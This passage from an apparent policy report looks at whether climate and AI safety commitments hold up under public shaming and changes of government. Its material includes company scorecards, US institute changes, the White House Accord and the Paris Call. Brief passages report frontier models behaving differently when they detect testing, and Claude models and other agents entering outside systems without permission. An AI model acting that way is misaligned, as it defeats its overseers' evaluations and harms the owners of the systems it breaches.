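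These results probably overstate what happens in practice. Everyone in the shaming groups read the criticism, whereas many voters would never hear about a poor review in Bonn. The question was also about the government's policy, and Tingley and Tomz expect criticism to have less effect on approval of a politician, whom voters judge on many other things. The government in the scenario had made the promise itself, so the experiments don't measure how people react when a new leader abandons a predecessor's promise.

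Earlier experiments suggest that a promise can build public support before anyone breaks it. In *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, Tingley (2019) reported that Americans were much more supportive of emissions controls in scenarios where the country had joined the Paris Agreement, even though the agreement's targets are voluntary.

### Which governments does shaming reach?

People who take part in climate negotiations expect shaming to work best on governments that already want to act. Astrid Dannenberg, Marcel Lumkowsky, Emily Carlton and David Victor surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientific experts who had registered for UN climate summits. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports that 77 percent favoured using the transparency reports to compare countries' efforts, and 57 percent expected naming and shaming to substantially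 affect their own country's climate performance.

Those who expected naming and shaming to work tended to come from democracies with good institutions, strong public concern about climate change and credible pledges, especially in Europe. They expected it to work less well in the United States and least well in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China. The researchers think this pressure may have helped keep European governments from retreating when Russia cut gas supplies and coal became more attractive. This is plausible, but those governments also had their own climate laws and a reason to stop depending on imported fuel.

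This survey measures expectations rather than results, and its respondents have spent much of their careers on the process they were judging. They wanted scientists and neutral international bodies to do the shaming, which Carlton thinks is unrealistic because organisations such as the UN need governments' cooperation. Campaign groups and journalists are more willing to embarrass a government.

The findings seem at odds with Fransen and Meckling's, in which less democratic governments worried more about credibility. But a government that dislikes criticism can avoid it by promising so little that it can't later be shamed for falling short.

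Two survey experiments in Brazil found only a mild form of the nationalist backlash that critics of shaming fear. Spektor, Mignozzetti and Fasolin report in *Does Foreign Climate Shaming Lead to Nationalist Backlash?* (New Security Beat) that strongly nationalist Brazilians were less willing than others to respond to foreign criticism with regret. Most of them questioned the critics' motives, but few wanted Brazil to defy the criticism by doing more of what it was accused of.

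Hostile leaders themselves have sometimes made concessions under criticism, though usually small ones:

- Campaigners at the UN climate talks gave Stephen Harper's Canada their award for the worst performance five years in a row. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol at the end of the fifth year.
- Tony Abbott had refused to pay into the Green Climate Fund. In December 2014, after weeks of criticism at home and abroad, Australia pledged A$200 million, but he did not bring back the carbon price.
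- In August 2019 Emmanuel Macron accused Jair Bolsonaro of lying about the environment and threatened to block a trade deal. Bolsonaro sent soldiers to fight fires in the Amazon and banned burning for 60 days. Deforestation kept rising for two more years.

Abbott and Bolsonaro both made visible concessions that were fairly easy to make, and kept the policies they had campaigned for. Bolsonaro also faced Macron's threat over trade, so shaming was not the only pressure on him. When a leader has campaigned against a promise, supporters may take criticism from abroad as confirmation that he is keeping his word to them.

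### What does being judged add to being seen?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested the effect of peer judgement in a laboratory. They divided 195 German students into groups of five and gave each student 5 chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20, and each chip beyond 50 reduced the chance of that loss by two percentage points. The group did best if everyone contributed all their chips, but contributing a €1 chip always cost its owner more than it returned to them.

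Each group chose a target, and its members made non-binding pledges and then contributed in two stages. In some groups, the players also graded one another on the scale used in German schools, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. Players in every group saw one another's pledges and contributions, so the experiment isolates what grading adds to transparency.

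Grading raised pledges much more than contributions. Pledges were higher in all three versions with grades, although the evidence for some increases was weak. Contributions rose noticeably only when the grading came at the end. Groups in that version gave an average of about 69 chips, compared with 58 in groups without grades, and the chance of the €20 loss fell from 84 to 62 percent. Even this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is unsurprising with only about ten groups in each version.

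The final grades arrived too late to change anyone's contributions, so any effect must have come from players expecting to be judged. For a review to influence a real government in this way, it would have to be predictable and happen while the same people are in office, because a president who left before the review would not be graded.

*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports a second experiment, which combined social pressure with money. At a university in Singapore, 371 participants played a game in groups of three. Producing more earned a player more but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out their earnings for the round. Some groups made pledges, some also had automatic fines for exceeding them, and some rated one another's behaviour, with a tree planted in the winner's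 name.

Most players joined the agreements and kept their pledges, yet none of these measures reduced emissions because the pledges were too weak. Given the payoffs, three self-interested players would produce about 26 units each, while the group would earn the most if each produced about 19. A player who pledged 26 could therefore keep the promise and avoid every fine without giving up anything. Downs and colleagues raised the same objection to treating high compliance with treaties as evidence that they work, and it also applies to a company that sets its own risk thresholds.

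### What AI companies report under the Hiroshima code

The OECD's reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code is the closest AI equivalent to the climate transparency reports. The first questionnaire had seven parts:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages those risks and secures its systems;
- what it publishes about its models;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
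- how it helps people recognise AI-generated content;
- what safety research it pays for;
- how its work benefits society.

Organisations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers. Most of the questions are about how a company does something, so it can answer them fully without giving a test result or a risk threshold, or naming a model it decided not to release. A reader can compare two companies' descriptions of their testing but can't tell which tested more thoroughly.

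Nobody audits the companies' answers or questions companies about them, so a company that gives a vague answer doesn't have to explain it. Experts and other governments do provide this kind of scrutiny for climate reports.

Participation is also voluntary. Anthropic and Google both reported in the first round but were missing from the 2026 list of organisations that had pledged to report. They could still file, and both publish a good deal about safety elsewhere. But no rule requires a company to keep reporting, and no committee asks for an explanation if it stops.

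The scheme has run for less than two years, and its first reports mostly described what companies were already doing. It may still be useful, because preparing an answer can force a company to decide who is responsible for a risk. Showing that it has made any company safer would require comparing later reports with earlier ones, which is difficult when the questions change and some of the largest developers may not report again.

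### Scorecards from outside

Independent groups have made some of the judgements that the official schemes avoid. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, a website that appeared in February 2025 as the deadline for the companies' safety frameworks passed, grades each framework. Its creator thought compliance and quality were both much worse than expected and that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were, but asked readers not to take the grades too seriously.

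Two of the frameworks published around that time show why grading them is hard. Meta promised certain protections against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. An outsider would have to know what was practicable for Meta, or how Google judged its competitors' protocols, to say that either company had broken its commitment.

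The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The panel uses public documents and a survey that companies may decline to answer. Six companies appeared in all of its first three editions:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
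|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI | D | F | D |

Five of the six companies improved over the year, as one would expect if the index put pressure on them. But the questions and some of the graders changed between editions, a company can raise its score by publishing a policy it already had, and governments were preparing binding rules during the same period. Companies have so far improved most in areas where publishing a document is enough to raise their grade. Grades were much worse for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people, and no company scored above a D on it in either 2025 edition.

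Simply listing which companies have published a safety framework had little effect on the six Seoul signatories that still had none in December 2025. Most of those six depend less on American or British opinion than Google or OpenAI do.

### Accusations against Google, xAI and OpenAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental. It published a short safety document about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April, which mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, organised the letter. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name the outside testers.

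Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It could make that claim because the Seoul text doesn't define deployment or set a deadline for reporting on each model. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a safety document and a separate report on severe risks at about the same time.

This was an improvement, but the letter may not have caused it. Google had published a safety document on time with another model on 1 August, four weeks before the letter, and journalists had been criticising the delay since April. European obligations for general-purpose models also began to apply in August 2025, and in September California passed a law requiring large developers to publish such reports when they release a frontier model.

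xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its critics an easier target. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible. On 20 August xAI published both a finished framework and a report on Grok 4, six weeks after releasing the model. The company did what its critics had asked, though too late for anyone to use the report in deciding whether the model should go on sale.

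A press report accusing OpenAI of breaking a promise achieved less. In July 2023 the company promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. The team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it anything close to that share. The report didn't bring the team back, and outsiders couldn't check the claim because OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its computing power.

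In the same month, OpenAI backed down within a week on a different matter. Vox had obtained exit agreements that could strip former employees of their shares in the company if they criticised it. OpenAI apologised and released most former employees from the restriction. Vox had the documents, many current and former employees were personally affected, and the company could fix the problem with a letter, whereas keeping its promise on computing power would have been far more expensive.

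In these cases, criticism got companies to publish an overdue document or drop a contract clause, but none of them withdrew a model or visibly moved more resources into safety. Four episodes are too few to establish a pattern, and they come from companies whose staff and customers follow this kind of news. A company that sells mainly to other businesses, or sells in a country where the press ignores AI safety, could probably ignore the same criticism more easily.

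### What outsiders can see

Researchers can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from how much coal, oil and gas it burns, and much of that information is available from trade figures and energy markets. Satellites show deforestation and large methane leaks. Estimates are less certain for farms and forests, but a government can't hide a large rise in emissions by refusing to report. Researchers could still estimate American emissions after the Trump administration stopped submitting official figures.

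Much less of the work on AI safety leaves evidence that outsiders can find:

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What the company has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it is online, and since when | Whether staff follow it |
| Test models before release | The dates of the release and the report | Which tests it ran, when, and any results it left out |
| Keep risks below a threshold | How the released model behaves | How unreleased models behave, and how it judged the remaining risk |
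| Protect model weights | Thefts that become public | Its security measures, and thefts it has kept quiet |
| Assign resources to safety | Job advertisements and resignations | Budgets and computing power |

The Google and xAI episodes both concerned things in the middle column. Anyone could compare the release date with the report date. Outsiders learned of the dispute about OpenAI's computing power only because of insiders. Criticism therefore tends to focus on missing documents, which gives companies more reason to publish on time than to test thoroughly.

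Disclosure alone wouldn't make companies accountable. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: others can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can require it to justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Rost judges that American regulation of medical devices meets all three. The Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of its decisions, questions manufacturers and can order a recall. The Hiroshima scheme lets others observe some of what organisations do, but it has no body that can demand an explanation or impose a penalty.

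Recent frontier AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. This adds a difficulty that Rost thinks disclosure can't solve. A company could publish every test it ran and still give outsiders, and itself, the wrong idea of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

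## What happened to AI safety commitments when governments changed?

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea have all changed leaders since signing the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Only Donald Trump took office opposed to his predecessor's AI policy, after his party campaigned in 2024 on repealing Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The other new leaders had no particular objection to the safety commitments they inherited.

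The founding AI texts set no numerical targets, so scoring them takes more judgement than scoring climate pledges. In the table, ambition means what a government asked of AI developers and promised to do itself. Delivery means carrying out the testing, research and international cooperation it had promised.

| Turnover | Membership | Ambition | Delivery | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2025, Biden to Trump | Kept | Lowered, later partly raised | Weakened | Kept, but redirected |
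| UK 2024, Sunak to Starmer | Kept | Kept | No clear change | Kept |
| Canada 2025, Trudeau to Carney | Kept | Kept | No clear change | Kept |
| Japan 2024, Kishida to Ishiba, then Takaichi | Kept | Kept | No clear change | Kept |
| South Korea 2025, Yoon to Lee | Kept | Kept | No clear change | Kept |

All five countries remained signatories to the Bletchley Declaration, but staying in is easy because it requires so little of them. Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement twice but never renounced Bletchley.

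### Trump revoked Biden's order and let the company promises lapse

Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Unlike the companies' promises, the order was binding. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to notify the government and share its safety test results. On 23 January, Trump told officials to review everything the government had done under the order and undo whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

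The revocation did not affect the voluntary commitments of July 2023, because they were a separate document. The Trump administration never formally withdrew them, and it did not need to, since it could let them lapse by doing nothing.

The government was still adding to this work six months before Trump took office. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) announced that another company had signed the voluntary commitments and that the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute had released new guidance. The guidance described how developers could prevent misuse of their models and be more open about their products.

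At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and had come to talk about opportunity. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement, but the United States refused. That refusal is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it seems, because the statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and the British government, which still supported safety testing, also refused to sign.

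### The American institute survived under two new names

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would focus on risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and would also examine foreign models. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence".

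The administration did give the centre real work. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 put the centre in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government itself. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

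Some of the institute's projects also continued through the change of government. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, developed the idea for a partnership in conversations with the original institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). They announced the partnership in February 2025, after Trump had taken office, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. Twenty months later they published a test of 600 questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

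But the centre is small, and its leadership has been unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Congress had allowed the original institute up to $10 million in 2024, so this isn't a cut, but the technology has advanced a great deal since then. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent agency has been standing in.

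The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. This is the clearest case of a government delivering less on its commitments. The government may still be testing as much as before, but other countries and the public can no longer learn from the results.

In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that political staff might suppress or soften findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought the centre could gain influence and perhaps money.

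Both could be right, but moving the testing programme from the Commerce Department to the White House would probably make it easier for the next president to drop. White House staff largely change when a president leaves, whereas most civil servants at the Commerce Department stay.

### Testing before release came back in 2026

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the original institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration adopted a similar idea in a June 2026 executive order, which called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to create a licensing system.

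The government's actions that month left companies less choice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

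Biden's administration negotiated the original promises but never forced a company to withdraw a model. Its hostile successor went much further by doing so. This also changed what "voluntary" means, since a company that has watched officials take a competitor's models off the market has a strong reason to cooperate with their tests. In Melnick and Smith's terms, the penalty for refusing rose, and companies probably fear lost business more than criticism.

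The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models on 3 August. The framework tests models' hacking abilities and came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

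Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them, but there is less reason to hide the rules on who takes part and what happens after a bad result. If those rules stay secret, a later government could abandon the framework without outsiders knowing which promises it had dropped.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company undertook to set up four layers of control:

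- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved.

The first layer covers cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also requires companies to ensure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but said they would carry them out whether or not they were required to.

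Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Trump also continued to oppose federal legislation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In that respect Vance's position had changed little since Paris, although the administration was now asking companies for outside audits.

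The Accord had no dates at first. In early October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It adopted a charter that month, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, set out in full:

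| Part of the Accord | What each company will do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

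Unlike the 2023 promises, the Accord has dates, which make it easier to check, but most are deadlines for starting something. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet. Each company also chooses its own auditor and writes its own internal standards, much as the Seoul signatories choose their own risk thresholds.

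### Did the Accord revive the old promises or replace them?

One possible reading is that a hostile successor dropped the "AI safety" label and later returned to part of the content. A less generous reading is that the 2023 promises failed and the Accord is a new, weaker substitute. Comparing the two texts gives some support to both readings.

| | Promises to Biden, 2023–24 | Accord with Trump, 2026 |
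|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 6 |
| Dangerous capabilities | Test before release | Monitor in training and deployment |
| Outside scrutiny | Experts attack the models | An auditor or evaluator checks the controls |
| Board oversight | Not included | Independent committee |
| Public reports on models | Included | Not included |
| Protection of model weights | Included | Not included |
| Sharing risk information with governments | Included | Not included |
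| Dates | None | Agreed two months after signing |

Five of the six companies in the Accord had also signed the voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and the sixth, xAI, is new. Eleven earlier signatories are missing, including Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. Some of the others don't build frontier models, so their absence matters less, but the absence of Microsoft and Amazon is harder to dismiss.

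The Accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments companies made to Biden, but stronger in some areas. It adds an independent audit and a board committee, and it addresses models that break into other systems on their own, which the 2023 text barely covered. Its most damaging omission is public reporting. The auditor and the board learn whether the controls work, but outsiders may have to take the company's word for it. The Seoul commitments also require a company to stop if it can't make a model safe, and none of the Accord's four layers includes that requirement.

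The timing better explains why the Accord appeared. It followed disclosures by three signatories about models that had reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic alone had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called the Accord Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Some developers had also been calling for slower development.

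A government with no inherited promises, facing the same incidents and public alarm, might well have asked the companies for something similar. The promises to Biden were the main thing that could have restrained the new administration between January 2025 and the incidents of 2026, but they had little visible effect on what it did.

The case for continuity is stronger for government testing than for the 2023 promises, which look more like something Trump replaced than something he kept. The administration could arrange tests of new models in 2026 partly because it still had an office that knew how to run them and had worked with the companies since 2024. This fits the argument that a predecessor can make a successor's work easier by leaving a working institution behind.

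The signatories disagree about how much they agreed to. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the Accord as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

### Britain changed the name and kept the money

Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and was, if anything, more ambitious about AI safety. It had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, though it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. The new government kept the AI Safety Institute that Rishi Sunak had created, along with much of its staff and its agreements with developers.

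In February 2025 the British government made two decisions within a few days that looked like a retreat. It refused to sign the Paris summit statement, and it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Under a narrower remit, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Britain's reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement were different from Washington's. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet note in their RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, that Britain thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and neglected security. Because Britain kept funding its institute, they thought the refusal might be a defence of the Bletchley approach. Critics suspected that Starmer mainly wanted to stay close to Trump, which his government denied.

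The budget supports the more favourable view. Sunak's government started the work with £100 million in 2023. By November 2026 the institute was receiving roughly $80 million a year, judging by the comparison in ABC News, even though Britain has no developer as large as the leading American ones. The institute dropped some subjects when it was renamed, but its main job had always been testing frontier models for severe risks.

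Britain is therefore a good example of a promise surviving an ordinary election. It was a fairly easy test, though, because both main parties supported the institute and its work had become one of the few areas of AI policy in which Britain was a world leader. Nobody yet knows how the institute would fare under a government that disliked it.

### Canada, Japan and South Korea

In Canada, Justin Trudeau's government opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau in March 2025 and kept the institute. But Evan Solomon, whom Carney appointed as the country's first AI minister, said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits.

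Japan has had two new prime ministers since Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima process in 2023, but both came from his party. Japan's AI safety institute opened in February 2024 and is still open more than two years after Kishida left office.

South Korea had the most dramatic change of government. Yoon Suk Yeol co-hosted the Seoul summit, and his government opened a safety institute in November 2024, a week before he declared martial law. Parliament impeached him, and Lee Jae-myung of the opposition won the presidency in June 2025. Lee aimed to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers, but he didn't campaign against the institute, and his government kept it.

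These cases suggest that a safety institute can easily survive a change of government when the new leader has no strong views about it. They provide little evidence about how well the institutes have worked since then, and the three countries had made few promises specific enough for a new government to break.

### The summits lost interest in safety without a change of host government

The French summit of February 2025 differed sharply from the two before it. More than 100 countries took part, and the organisers widened the agenda to culture, investment and the public uses of AI. Campos and Touzet complained that the organisers sidelined the scientific report on AI risks and left out any follow-up on the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul to publish in time for Paris. The companies' first deadline passed without any check at the summit on which of them had met it.

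Campos and Touzet wanted a stronger focus on risk, so their description of a "setback" partly reflects their view of what summits should be for. But the missing follow-up was a failure to deliver, and a change of leadership can't explain it. Emmanuel Macron was president when France signed the Bletchley Declaration, when it hosted the summit, and when it gathered governments and companies in November 2026 to sign a new text on AI safety. His priorities changed twice without an election, and the second change came after the same incidents that preceded the White House Accord.

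India hosted the next summit in February 2026. According to MeriTalk, the New Delhi Declaration emphasised "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions, whereas Bletchley had focused heavily on safety. MeriTalk also noted that the new emphasis fitted the Trump administration's positions. The United States endorsed the declaration, having refused to endorse the Paris statement a year earlier. It returned to the summit process partly because the text was less ambitious, a trade-off between ambition and membership also seen in the climate record.

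Ten members, counting the European Union, launched the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election, with the United States as first chair. By mid-2025 they had run three joint testing exercises, including one on AI agents. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over coordination.

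The American institute, the British one and the network have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The change probably helped the American institute survive, because the administration would have found it awkward to defend the office under the name it had under Biden. But it survived with a narrower mandate. Work on bias and other harms to society largely disappeared from both the American and British institutes, while testing for hacking and weapons risks continued.

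### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

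The signatories agreed to:

- develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including the risk of losing control of them;
- publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository;
- comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation;
- share information about serious incidents and support rapid alert systems.

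Governments also promised confidential channels for employees to report serious risks without retaliation. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a company considerable room to refuse.

The developers' firmest promise in the Paris Call is to build mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, including during training and internal use. This goes further than the Seoul commitments, which didn't specify such a mechanism. But the Seoul commitments set a condition for stopping, while the Paris Call leaves open when a company should stop. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the text sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth.

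The Call builds on earlier promises, at least on paper. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), credits the Hiroshima process and the Seoul company commitments with laying the groundwork for cooperation, and recognises a role for the renamed network of institutes. The White House Accord, by contrast, reads as a fresh start. Signatories can still break a promise they have cited, but it is harder for them to pretend that it has expired.

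Five of the nine governments come from the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley: Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. All but France have changed their top leader since then, so new leaders in four countries chose to sign a new safety text. Their decision is better evidence of durability than an old signature that nobody withdrew. But the other 23 Bletchley countries are absent from the new text, including South Korea, which hosted the second summit.

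The United States and China didn't sign the Call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. Google and Meta didn't sign either. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Call. The other four promised Trump an outside audit but have made no matching promise to the governments in Paris. If a later American president loses interest in the Accord, those four will have no commitment under the Call to replace it.

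## Have AI companies kept the promises they made to governments?

Most large AI companies have published what they promised to publish. They have a poorer record on promises that cost more to keep or that outsiders can't check, and some have since loosened the rules they wrote for themselves. No government tracks whether companies keep these promises, so the evidence comes mostly from researchers who compare the promises with what companies disclose.

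### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most complete check, covering all 16 companies that accepted the Biden administration's eight commitments. They scored each company on 30 indicators, each a phrase from the commitments, such as having a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the phrase describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

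The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the study's cut-off date. Scores varied even more between promises than between companies:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
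| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what its models shouldn't be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every risk on the White House list | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

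All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with governments because they had testing agreements with the same institute. Both points therefore depended on an office that Trump could have closed.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of them scored zero. They scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 percent, but half of them made no models that generate audio or images and received the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent.

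A company that scored zero on a promise may still have acted on it. Only one of the eight promises was to publish information, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories also barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect. But Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other behaviour worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

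The scores also can't show whether signing led a company to change anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to what it had promised. Von Stein raised the same problem about treaties.

The study used information up to 31 December 2024, twenty days before Trump took office. It is a useful baseline, but it can't show whether companies did less after the government that had received their promises left office. The Future of Life Institute's later grades don't show this either, because they measure different things.

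### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The first step of the Seoul commitments, publishing a safety framework, is easier to check. In December 2025, METR listed twelve companies that had published one. They included nine of the eleven American signatories but only three of the nine from other countries (Cohere, Naver and G42).

Six of the remaining eight had published nothing, according to METR's separate tracker. The other two, IBM and Samsung, are on neither list, so the number of signatories without a framework was six or eight, depending on whether those two are included. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, suggests that the number with a framework was still twelve in March 2026.

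The summit deadline seems to have prompted some companies to act. Wildeford wrote from Paris in February 2025, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had just released frameworks and that Google DeepMind had updated its own.

A published framework may not contain what the company promised. METR found that only nine of the twelve frameworks included capability thresholds, which are the abilities that would make a model need stronger safeguards. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. A company could define an intolerable risk without such thresholds, but on this count fewer than half of the twenty signatories had clearly done what clause II asks.

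Companies did worse on Clause IV, the promise not to develop or deploy a model that can't be made safe. Only six had frameworks that set conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

### OpenAI loosened its rules in 2025 and tightened them in 2026

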